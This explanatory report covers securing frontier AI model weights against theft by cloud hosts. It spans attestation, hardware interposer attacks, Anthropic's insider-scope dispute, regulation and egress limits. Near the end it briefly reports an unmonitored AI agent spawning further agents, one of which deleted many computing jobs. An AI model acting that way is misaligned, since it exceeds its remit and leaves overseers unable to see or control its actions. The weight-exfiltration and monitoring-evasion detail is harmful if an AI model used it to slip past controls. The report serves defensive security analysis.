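Weights must be unencrypted inside the AI chip while it calculates with them. Nvidia's design blocks the host's usual ways of reading the chip's memory, including through the management controller. It also disables the chip's performance counters, because the host could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Developers can turn the counters back on in a testing mode, but the attestation report shows this, so a careful developer can refuse to send its key to a chip in that mode.

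Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested how well Nvidia's H100 chip hides information from a hostile host. They read every address in the chip's control area. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not publicly explained all of them. The contents of commands to the chip were encrypted, but the labels around them were not. A host could follow the order of commands, estimate the size of some data transfers from their timing, and watch the chip erase its memory.

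These leaks reveal how a model is running rather than its weights, though they could help someone guess its architecture. Gu and colleagues also found that a host could alter some unencrypted labels, and so might be able to reorder or repeat commands. They reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not examine the part of Nvidia's software that moves the weights, because its code is secret, so they could only reason about how it should work.

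The links between the chips running a large model also need protection. Nvidia left this traffic unencrypted in the H100 and related chips to preserve speed. Its next generation, Blackwell, encrypts traffic among up to eight chips. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends encryption to a full rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Protected computing therefore gives developers noticeably less security on older hardware.

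### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on confidential computing on the main processor. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects the processor to the wrong parts of memory. The attacker can then corrupt protected data or replace it with an older version. KU Leuven put the cost of the device at under 50 euros.

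WireTap, a passive attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the secret key that an Intel processor used to sign attestation reports, on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. The Hacker News (2025) noted that an attacker could install the interposer either by gaining physical access to the server or by tampering with it in the supply chain. Someone with supplier access could in theory install it before the host received the machine.

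Both of those attacks worked on DDR4, an older kind of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 from secondhand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a host normally has.

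TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted versions are identical, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting anything. Intel used a stronger method in its earlier chips for personal computers, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The newer method can protect a terabyte, which is closer to what a large AI model needs.

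The table compares the three attacks with a software attack from 2026. SGX is an older Intel system that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Chips affected | What the researchers obtained | Effect on Nvidia's attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Motherboard and host software | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | Not tested, but a risk on older AMD servers |
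| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Motherboard and host software | Third-generation Intel Xeon | An SGX attestation key | No direct effect, since these chips lack TDX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Motherboard and host software | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Passed without any protection in place |
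| BadFuse (2026) | None | Host software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys | Not tested, but a risk on these servers |

The fall in price matters mainly because data-center technicians can now afford the attack. They already have access to the servers, and the equipment now costs a week or two of their wages. An intelligence agency could always have paid $170,000, but getting to the server was harder.

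### What a forged report means for Nvidia's chips

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking the company's chip, using a machine that ran AI software with no protection. They used a stolen Intel key to forge the main processor's report, then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own. Nvidia's report can prove that a genuine chip exists in the right state somewhere, but the developer relies on the main processor to show that its weights will go to that chip.

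The developer's server could accept the forged report and send the key that decrypts the model weights to a machine the thief can read. The thief would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights, which a host already has. Recovering one short key would be far easier than pulling a terabyte of weights through an interposer.

If the developer accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, a thief could take the attestation key from a server they had bought rather than the one that runs the model. Chuang and colleagues describe two defenses that some users of the technology are adopting. A developer can check that the machine is in a known data center, or keep a list of the individual processors allowed to receive its secrets. Either should stop a thief working at home, but a technician who attacks a listed processor in a known data center would still pass both checks.

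### Why the chip makers won't fix it

Intel and AMD both regard these attacks as outside the protection they promise for their products. Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, confirmed which processors the research covered and left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company did not plan to provide mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* said the same about Battering RAM.

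AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical-access attack on its security processor, and lists firmware updates from December 2025 that address it. Memory encryption is harder to change because it is built into the silicon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the problem with an update, so the affected processors will probably stay vulnerable until hosts replace them.

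The makers' position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents servers is usually more worried about hackers and other tenants than about the cloud company's technicians, and it can rely on the cloud company to lock the building. But the exclusion, which the draft SL5 standard also points out, leaves weights exposed to the host's own staff. The researchers' own advice was blunt: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas that confidential computing creates.)

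Nvidia's stated goal is more ambitious. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks", including interposers on the server's memory and on the link to the AI chip. Only "sophisticated" physical attacks are out of scope. However, Nvidia leaves protection of the main processor's memory to Intel and AMD, which treat interposers as out of scope altogether. The attacks of 2025 exploited this gap between what Nvidia aims to protect and what Intel and AMD cover. They are hard to call sophisticated, since hobbyists can build the device for $1,000. Nvidia published this version of its document in August 2025, before the attacks became public.

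### Software attacks on the same protections

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that needs no special hardware, so the exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it. Shen and Qin attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and extracted the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. Their attack assumes control of the host's software and firmware, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

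AMD had designed its keys so that one stolen from a chip with old firmware could not pass for one from an updated chip. But an attacker who has the underlying secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so the attack would still fool a developer that accepts only fully updated machines. Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security brief on the first part. They did not show that the attack works on later generations, and new AI servers generally have newer processors than Milan.

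They also changed the server's firmware through its management controller. On a Milan server, an attacker might be able to do the same without entering the building by taking over the controller remotely, perhaps with a flaw like AMI's, and also controlling the host's software. A hosting company with good physical security could therefore still be vulnerable if it updates its firmware slowly.

Other software flaws have affected the same AMD protections. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that let a host interfere with supposedly protected data, and a flaw Google discovered in 2025 that let a host load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. AMD has released fixes for both. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in the AMD and Intel systems. A successful attack on the protected virtual machine also defeats the protection of the Nvidia chip attached to it.

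Two other papers from 2026 describe direct attacks on the AI chip. *GPUBreach* describes how one program on a desktop or workstation chip could read another's memory by disturbing the memory cells. The attack recovered a secret key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The rate was low because each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond, while copying the entire memory took more than 10 seconds. Weights stay in memory for as long as the model is running, so a thief would have plenty of time to copy them. But the attacker must already be running a program on the same chip, and developers rarely share the chips that run their largest models.

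*PAGE404* (2026) examined Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip, which a host can split among several customers, and found a way to breach the separation between them. The paper's reviewers noted that the attack had not recovered a language model's inputs or outputs. The finding is an early sign of a risk on shared chips and has little relevance to a model that fully occupies its chips.

### How close researchers have come to stealing a model

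Researchers have extracted models in some experiments, but these were much smaller than frontier models. Gu and colleagues cite two projects, from 2020 and 2021, that reconstructed neural networks by watching unencrypted traffic inside a computer. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory. These experiments are better evidence about weight theft than the attacks on attestation keys, because the researchers obtained a working model. But a method that recovers a small network from its memory traffic may not work on one with a trillion weights spread over dozens of chips.

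TEE.fail shows that a valid attestation report does not guarantee protection if someone can open the server, however good the security is elsewhere. No theft of frontier weights by this method is publicly known. The experiment also doesn't show how likely the attack is to succeed in a working data center, because the researchers had their own machines, chose the software and could start again after every mistake. Installing an interposer in a data center means taking a server out of service and opening it, which the host's cameras and logs may record. However, technicians routinely open servers to replace memory, so the record might not look unusual.

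If nobody has published an attack on a component, it may be secure, or researchers may not have been able to examine it. Researchers have been unable to examine much of Nvidia's system because the company keeps most of the code secret and the newest chips are expensive and scarce. An intelligence agency could buy the chips and spend years studying them, and would have no reason to publish what it found.

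Confidential computing still makes theft harder. A dishonest administrator who could otherwise copy the weights with an ordinary command from a desk has to attack the hardware, find an unpatched flaw or deceive the developer's key server. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% when running a well-configured model, which is small compared with the benefit of stopping the easier attacks.

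A thief with physical access can also get around limits on data transfers. Someone who obtained the decryption key inside the data center could decrypt the weights there and carry them out on a disk, without sending a terabyte over a network that the developer or host might be monitoring.

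## Developers' security claims and the dispute over cloud staff

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will protect model weights, and some also report on their progress. These documents show what a developer has promised about its partners, but the developer usually writes the progress reports itself.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-3, which is not the same as RAND's SL3, is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed those safeguards.

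Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Only approved software can run on the company's devices. Anthropic also introduced what it called a preliminary egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

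The standard is supposed to leave Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It specifies which attackers count:

- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state programs that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to exploit unknown software flaws, and "sophisticated insiders".

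A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic excluded these insiders days before it activated ASL-3. The previous version of its policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

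Another clause requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard even if they run in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The ASL-3 report requires partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, separation between customers, penetration tests and protection against their own insiders. It does not explain how Anthropic checks that they do.

Anthropic's list of possible attacks includes those on cloud providers, but the physical attacks it describes are office break-ins and the coercion of employees. The omission of physical attacks on data centers is surprising, since the weights are mostly stored there.

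### Habryka's objection

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer Claude on its cloud. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was then in effect.

Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, so Habryka inferred that its weights were in many of their ordinary data centers, and that Microsoft's would now have them too. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, he argued, its staff could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. They could also alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different server. He thought a competent team with that much access could read the weights out of a running machine without much difficulty. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams,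 and its policy made no exception for teams at the companies hosting Claude.

Habryka also cited a paper Anthropic had published on confidential computing. The paper called for protections, most of which were not standard practice in data centers. He took this as a sign that Anthropic's hosts lacked some of them.

Habryka guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Both figures were personal estimates that he did not derive from past cases.

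Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought the chance was close to zero, because executives could go to prison and Microsoft would lose far more from getting caught than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks, and described conditions under which a theft might be profitable. If 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stolen weights made having it 10 percentage points more likely, the theft would be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would be profitable on average unless exposure cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. But this calculation counts only the company's gains and losses, and the executives who would have to approve the theft would be risking their own freedom.

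There is no public evidence that any of the three companies attempted a theft in the following year. That hardly tests Habryka's estimate, because he thought there was a 94% chance that none would, and a successful theft might have stayed secret.

Habryka complained that Anthropic had made security promises it apparently wasn't keeping. He had long considered those promises unrealistically ambitious, and he did not think it especially reckless to host Claude in these data centers.

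### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, including on cloud platforms. He said that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud company could extract the weights even with high-level executive support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Clinton's two answers are compatible. A host with all the controls Anthropic requires could still steal the weights, because its leaders can order staff to switch the controls off.

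Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also considered the threat out of scope. He cited CISA's definition of insider threats, which includes vendors and repair staff with authorized access. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such thefts, at least until AI became far more capable. At the ASL-3 stage he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a theft by Amazon or Google would do little to help them.

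That is a good argument for giving this threat a low priority, but it doesn't show that the policy excluded the threat. The policy's promise of protection from corporate espionage teams didn't depend on whether those teams would pass the weights to terrorists.

### Who counts as an insider

The footnote's definition can support Karnofsky's reading because it depends on access to machines and doesn't mention who employs the insider. A technician who repairs the servers running Claude has access to systems that process model weights, and so does anyone who can log in to administer those servers.

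The surrounding text fits Habryka's reading better, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and partners have a separate clause. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explained the change by saying that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. Habryka estimated that the broad definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights, and expected most people who met the definition to be Anthropic's own staff.

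Karnofsky then explained that he had associated sophisticated insiders with people who had permission to access the weights. Even after asking colleagues, he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems instead. His narrower definition weakened his original reply, because very few data-center staff would have permission to access the weights. The table applies each reading to someone who helps a corporate espionage team steal Claude. "Covered" means Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against that person.

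| Person | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders are anyone with access to the machines | Sophisticated insiders have permission to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud technician who repairs the servers | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Cloud executive without permission to access the weights | Covered | Excluded if the executive can get access to the machines | Covered |
| Cloud engineer with permission to access the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
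| Anthropic engineer with permission to access the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Only the middle reading excludes most of the people Habryka was worried about, and Karnofsky did not stick to it. Under his narrower definition, Anthropic kept its promise only if a host's staff could not steal the weights without permission. Karnofsky guessed that they would find this quite difficult, but he wasn't confident. The hardware attacks published in 2025 are a reason to doubt his guess, although nobody has demonstrated them on a machine running Claude.

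Anthropic might have had a better defense if it had pointed to its exclusion of about ten well-resourced groups. The exclusion is worded in terms of what a group can do, whether or not a particular theft requires that ability, and Google and Microsoft certainly employ people who can find unknown software flaws. Habryka had considered this argument and rejected it because he thought the theft would need no such flaws, and that if these companies counted, so would many more than ten others. He also had a point about the exclusion's purpose, since a promise to resist corporate espionage is worth much less if it leaves out the companies best placed to commit it.

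On balance, Habryka's reading is closer to what the policy said. But outsiders don't know what protections Anthropic had negotiated with its hosts, so they can't conclude that it broke the policy.

### What changed in later versions

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and removed the list of attackers and the clause on third-party environments. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must check whether major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with it.

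The policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for more dangerous models, but Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation alone. For AI that can automate research, the recommendation makes an exception for companies bound by a credible safety regime, which would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could stop counting them as potential thieves without adding any protection at their data centers.

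Anthropic kept the disputed definition in its February 2026 risk report. It still described its program as protecting against corporate espionage but excluded insiders with access to systems that process model weights, and it did not specify whether a host's employees were insiders. The rewrite therefore ended the argument about whether Anthropic was violating a commitment, mostly because it removed the commitment, but it did not resolve the practical issue.

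According to the same report, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, which required ASL-3 protections, through services including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is consistent with Habryka's account but doesn't prove it, because a cloud company can sell access to a model that runs on someone else's machines. A version of Claude for national security work was also available in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor its use.

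Anthropic was more open about its hosts in August. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company acknowledged that its exposure grows as it adds computing from providers whose security is not equally mature. It also expected thieves to become more interested in the weights as it closed easier routes, such as distillation. Anthropic believed that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

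In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the underlying machines. It said these areas matter more as it builds its own data centers and rents more machines without the host's usual software. It hopes to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027, but hasn't published the full list.

### Other developers' frameworks

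OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published frameworks in 2025, which they may have revised since. Anthropic had explicitly promised to resist corporate espionage teams, but none of these frameworks did. Their commitments were therefore harder to break, but outsiders could learn less from them about what protection to expect.

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires stronger security for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and hacking. Its suggested controls include vetting suppliers and having outside auditors check security regularly.
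- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, recommends RAND's levels for different capabilities, from SL2 up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Because RAND's levels cover the supply chain from SL3 upwards, a developer that followed them would have to include its partners.
- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, would limit access to a critically dangerous model to a small number of experts. Meta would protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical.

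These differences partly reflect how each company gets its computing power. The people who run Gemini's machines are mostly Google's own employees, while OpenAI, like Anthropic, is exposed to the staff of outside hosts. A developer that owns its data centers still has to protect its model weights from its technicians, but it can hire, supervise and dismiss them itself.

A framework also constrains a company only to the extent that the company is willing to accept inconvenient results. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to be careful with an obviously dangerous model that stays just below the threshold. If he's right, the frameworks indicate developers' priorities better than they predict what developers will do in a particular case.

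### What the law requires

Voluntary frameworks have become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Two sets of rules deal directly with the security of weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". That wording covers theft by a cloud company, whether its staff count as insiders or outsiders. Weights presumably still count as "unreleased" if a developer keeps them secret while selling access to the model.

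But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, and it places no duty on a cloud company merely for hosting someone else's model. A developer could comply by describing fairly weak protections accurately and then maintaining them. The law bans materially misleading statements about compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a vague framework may be legally safer for a developer than a specific one. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so the Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily the text a court would enforce.

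SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the law might not require a developer to report that its host had secretly copied a model.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, but Meta refused.

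The code is more specific than SB 53. A signatory must define which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, use confidential computing where appropriate, and restrict physical access to the data centers. A developer that rents its machines from a host can't do all this without the host's help, so the code applies to hosts indirectly, through whatever terms the developer can negotiate. Amazon's signature covers the models Amazon provides and does not make it responsible for Claude.

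Signatories must also report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of them. This would cover a theft from a host, provided the host told the developer.

### Audits and ratings

When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic held several security certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for information security management, and SOC 2 Type 2. A Type 2 audit tests whether controls worked over a period, so it is stronger evidence than the Type 1 audit that METR had passed. But these audits examine a general security program, and the certificates don't show whether a host's technician could copy a model. Outside auditors had also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic did not publish.

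The most relevant public audit is of a cloud host, Amazon. In the argument over Habryka's post, one defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro System, hardware and software designed so that no Amazon employee can log in to a customer's machine. In 2023 the security company NCC Group reviewed the system's design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. This is good evidence against the idea that a data-center manager could log in and copy Claude. But the claims concerned employees' access through Amazon's systems, and Habryka's scenario involved people opening the servers. The review also covered only Amazon, so it can't establish anything about other hosts.

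Ratings of developers are even less specific. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. RAND's assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Anthropic disputes, are more relevant. But a single grade for a developer can't show whether its least secure host would earn the same grade.

Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic also plans to have an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures, but this check won't assess whether the security works.

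The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights, including egress limits and two-person approval. rud.is found that Anthropic had redacted caveats to six of them and had not identified which six. Some of those caveats may concern partners. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Clinton's statement that there were no exceptions for cloud deployments is reassuring, but outsiders can't check it against the redacted text. A full outside review could resolve some of this uncertainty, because the reviewer would receive a version with almost no redactions.

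Even Anthropic's own records have gaps. In an incident described by rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. The agent started other agents, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Copying a file would not have interrupted anyone's work, so it might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

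An auditor would find it harder to check a cloud host than Anthropic's own systems. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras in its hosts' data centers, or access logs that a host could not alter. If he is right, Anthropic and any auditor would have to rely on each host's own records to learn whether the host's staff had opened a server running Claude.

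## Ways to narrow partner access and how far they have been tested

Developers can narrow a partner's access by changing contracts, software, hardware or buildings. Some of these measures exist only on paper, some are prototypes, and some are in daily use. Hardly anyone has published a test in which a person with a partner's access tried to take the weights, so daily use doesn't prove that a measure works.

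### Fewer sites and fewer people

The most dependable measure is to store the weights in fewer places, because a host that never holds a model can't lose it. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as early as SL2, because other controls depend on it. For example, a developer can't log or limit traffic from a copy it has lost track of.

At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping all the machines that can read a given copy of the weights in one building, as part of a "weight enclave." No network would connect one enclave to another, and anything too large for an enclave's outgoing connection would travel on encrypted disks. This would be a mild inconvenience for delivering a finished model but a serious obstacle to training one model across several data centers, because the machines have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede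 that such training might become infeasible.

No developer is publicly known to follow this rule, and Anthropic appears from its recent contracts to be doing the opposite. A less demanding compromise would be to keep the newest model at the two or three best-protected hosts and give the others older or smaller models. The developer would then be short of capacity mainly in the weeks after a launch, when customers most want the new model.

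The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests easing the conflict with restricted software interfaces, which let employees work with a model but make its weights hard to copy.

Anthropic already requires a second person to approve access to weights, so a thief gains less from taking over one employee's account. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing such a rule by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people, one of whom would have to be a specially vetted custodian. This would delay each request briefly and require someone to be on call at night.

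Two-person approval constrains a host much less. It covers only requests made through the developer's software, and a technician can open a server without making such a request. Anthropic therefore requires partners to have their own approval controls for model deployments, but the host's managers presumably choose both approvers.

### Developer-held keys and confidential inference

Encrypting the weights protects them from a host only if the host can't get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to arrange this. The cloud company's key service can release the key only to a machine that passes attestation, or the protected machine can generate the key itself. The first is convenient, but the host may then run the service that releases the key.

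A developer that runs its own key server doesn't have to trust the host with that decision. It can also block new copies from starting as soon as it suspects a problem, although copies already running would keep their weights in memory until they stopped. But the developer has to keep the key server available at all times, because no new copy of the model can start without it.

Confidential inference means running a trained model under confidential computing, so that the host cannot read the weights or the users' questions. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, wrote a paper with Anthropic that sets out design principles for this. The paper does not establish that any host runs Claude this way.

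The design still requires a good deal of trust in the host, which must guarantee that its hardware isolates the protected machine and that nobody can forge the attestation. Operators who cannot log in to the machine may still be able to duplicate it or change its security settings from an administrative console. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest restricting access to the console too, but acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such restrictions. They found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered some of the necessary guarantees.

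The paper also leaves out two things that matter for a frontier model. It covers the weights only while the model is answering questions, so an unprotected backup could defeat the whole arrangement, and it doesn't address the connections between AI chips.

Several companies now sell systems of this kind:

- **Google** lets customers run Gemini in their own data centers. Nvidia announced that its Blackwell chips and their confidential computing would make this possible. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reported that the arrangement was also meant to protect the model's owner. LaPan (2026), in *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*, announced that the hosting company Cirrascale was offering it.
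- **Nvidia** has published a general design for developers that want to do the same. In Nvidia's version, the customer receives an encrypted model and gets the key only if its machine passes attestation.
- **Red Hat**, a software company, takes a similar approach. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, it encrypts the entire package containing the model, which stays unreadable until it reaches a machine that has passed attestation.
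- **Cohere**, a smaller AI developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that it runs the model in a protected virtual machine.

Google's arrangement is the most demanding of these, because the customer has the encrypted weights and the machine and lacks only the key. Cirrascale even offers Gemini on systems with no outside connection. Google presumably can't monitor such a system remotely, and whatever releases the key probably has to be on the customer's premises. The customer also has unlimited time to try the hardware attacks that researchers have demonstrated. This is still a large improvement over handing over readable weights, but it adds a risk that Google would avoid by keeping the weights in its own data centers.

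Another drawback of Nvidia's design is that the developer doesn't see what users ask or what the model answers. Customers such as hospitals want that privacy, and the design could better protect the model against theft, but it prevents the developer from spotting misuse, such as someone using the model to plan an attack.

Confidential computing reduces speed only slightly. Google Cloud advertises minimal performance impact for its confidential AI machines, which fits Asad and Grunseid's measurements. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step but not yet ready for production. Products such as Google's show that it is now practical. They are weaker evidence that it would stop a determined host, because the companies selling them market them largely as protection for customers' data and have an interest in describing them favorably.

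### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit allows a developer's servers to send out only a small amount of data. Because model weights are so large, even an intruder who has taken over the servers completely can't get the weights out quickly. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the idea in 2024. Such a limit is relatively simple to enforce.

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection's speed gives the time it takes to copy. The times in the table are for a thief who can use the whole connection.

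| Limit | Two terabytes | After compression to one-sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |

The last column allows for a thief compressing the file before copying it out. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small open model about sixteenfold with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. A frontier model that its developer already stores in compressed form would shrink by less, although they also found signs that larger models are easier to compress. The column shows a plausible bad case, and a developer that sets its limit by the raw file size is too optimistic.

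Extra time helps only if someone notices the theft. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% daily chance that the defenders would detect the intruder, which means they would catch an 18.5-day theft less than 2% of the time and a 185-day theft 17% of the time. With a 10% daily chance, they would catch the 18.5-day theft 86% of the time. A developer that lowers its limit without improving its monitoring may gain very little.

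The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. If all of it left through one connection limited to that rate, a thief could take two terabytes in two days. If OpenAI spread the work evenly over ten sites, each would need only about 9 megabits per second, and stealing the same amount from one site would take 20 days. The theft would use the site's entire connection, so its customers would get no answers. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid causing an outage would need 200 days.

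Video makes low limits much harder to keep. Brown and colleagues estimate that a person who receives half an hour of video a day, along with speech and images, uses about 38,000 times as much data as someone who receives only text. They suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that send images and video to users, so that the servers with the most valuable weights can have a low limit.

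Compressing the model's answers would allow an even lower limit on outgoing data, because text is easier to compress than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The strongest model would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker one, which would write the full reply. This could greatly reduce the data leaving the strongest model's servers, but customers would lose some of the quality they pay for. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, which would be a smaller loss for most users.

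Anthropic has used a preliminary egress limit since May 2025. The company reported that it had to learn how data was leaving its systems to set up the limit, and that this made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions. It expected to lower the limit over time and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Anthropic has since shown that a developer can set some limit and still serve customers. Because Anthropic hasn't published the size of its limit, outsiders can't tell whether a thief would need hours or months to steal the weights.

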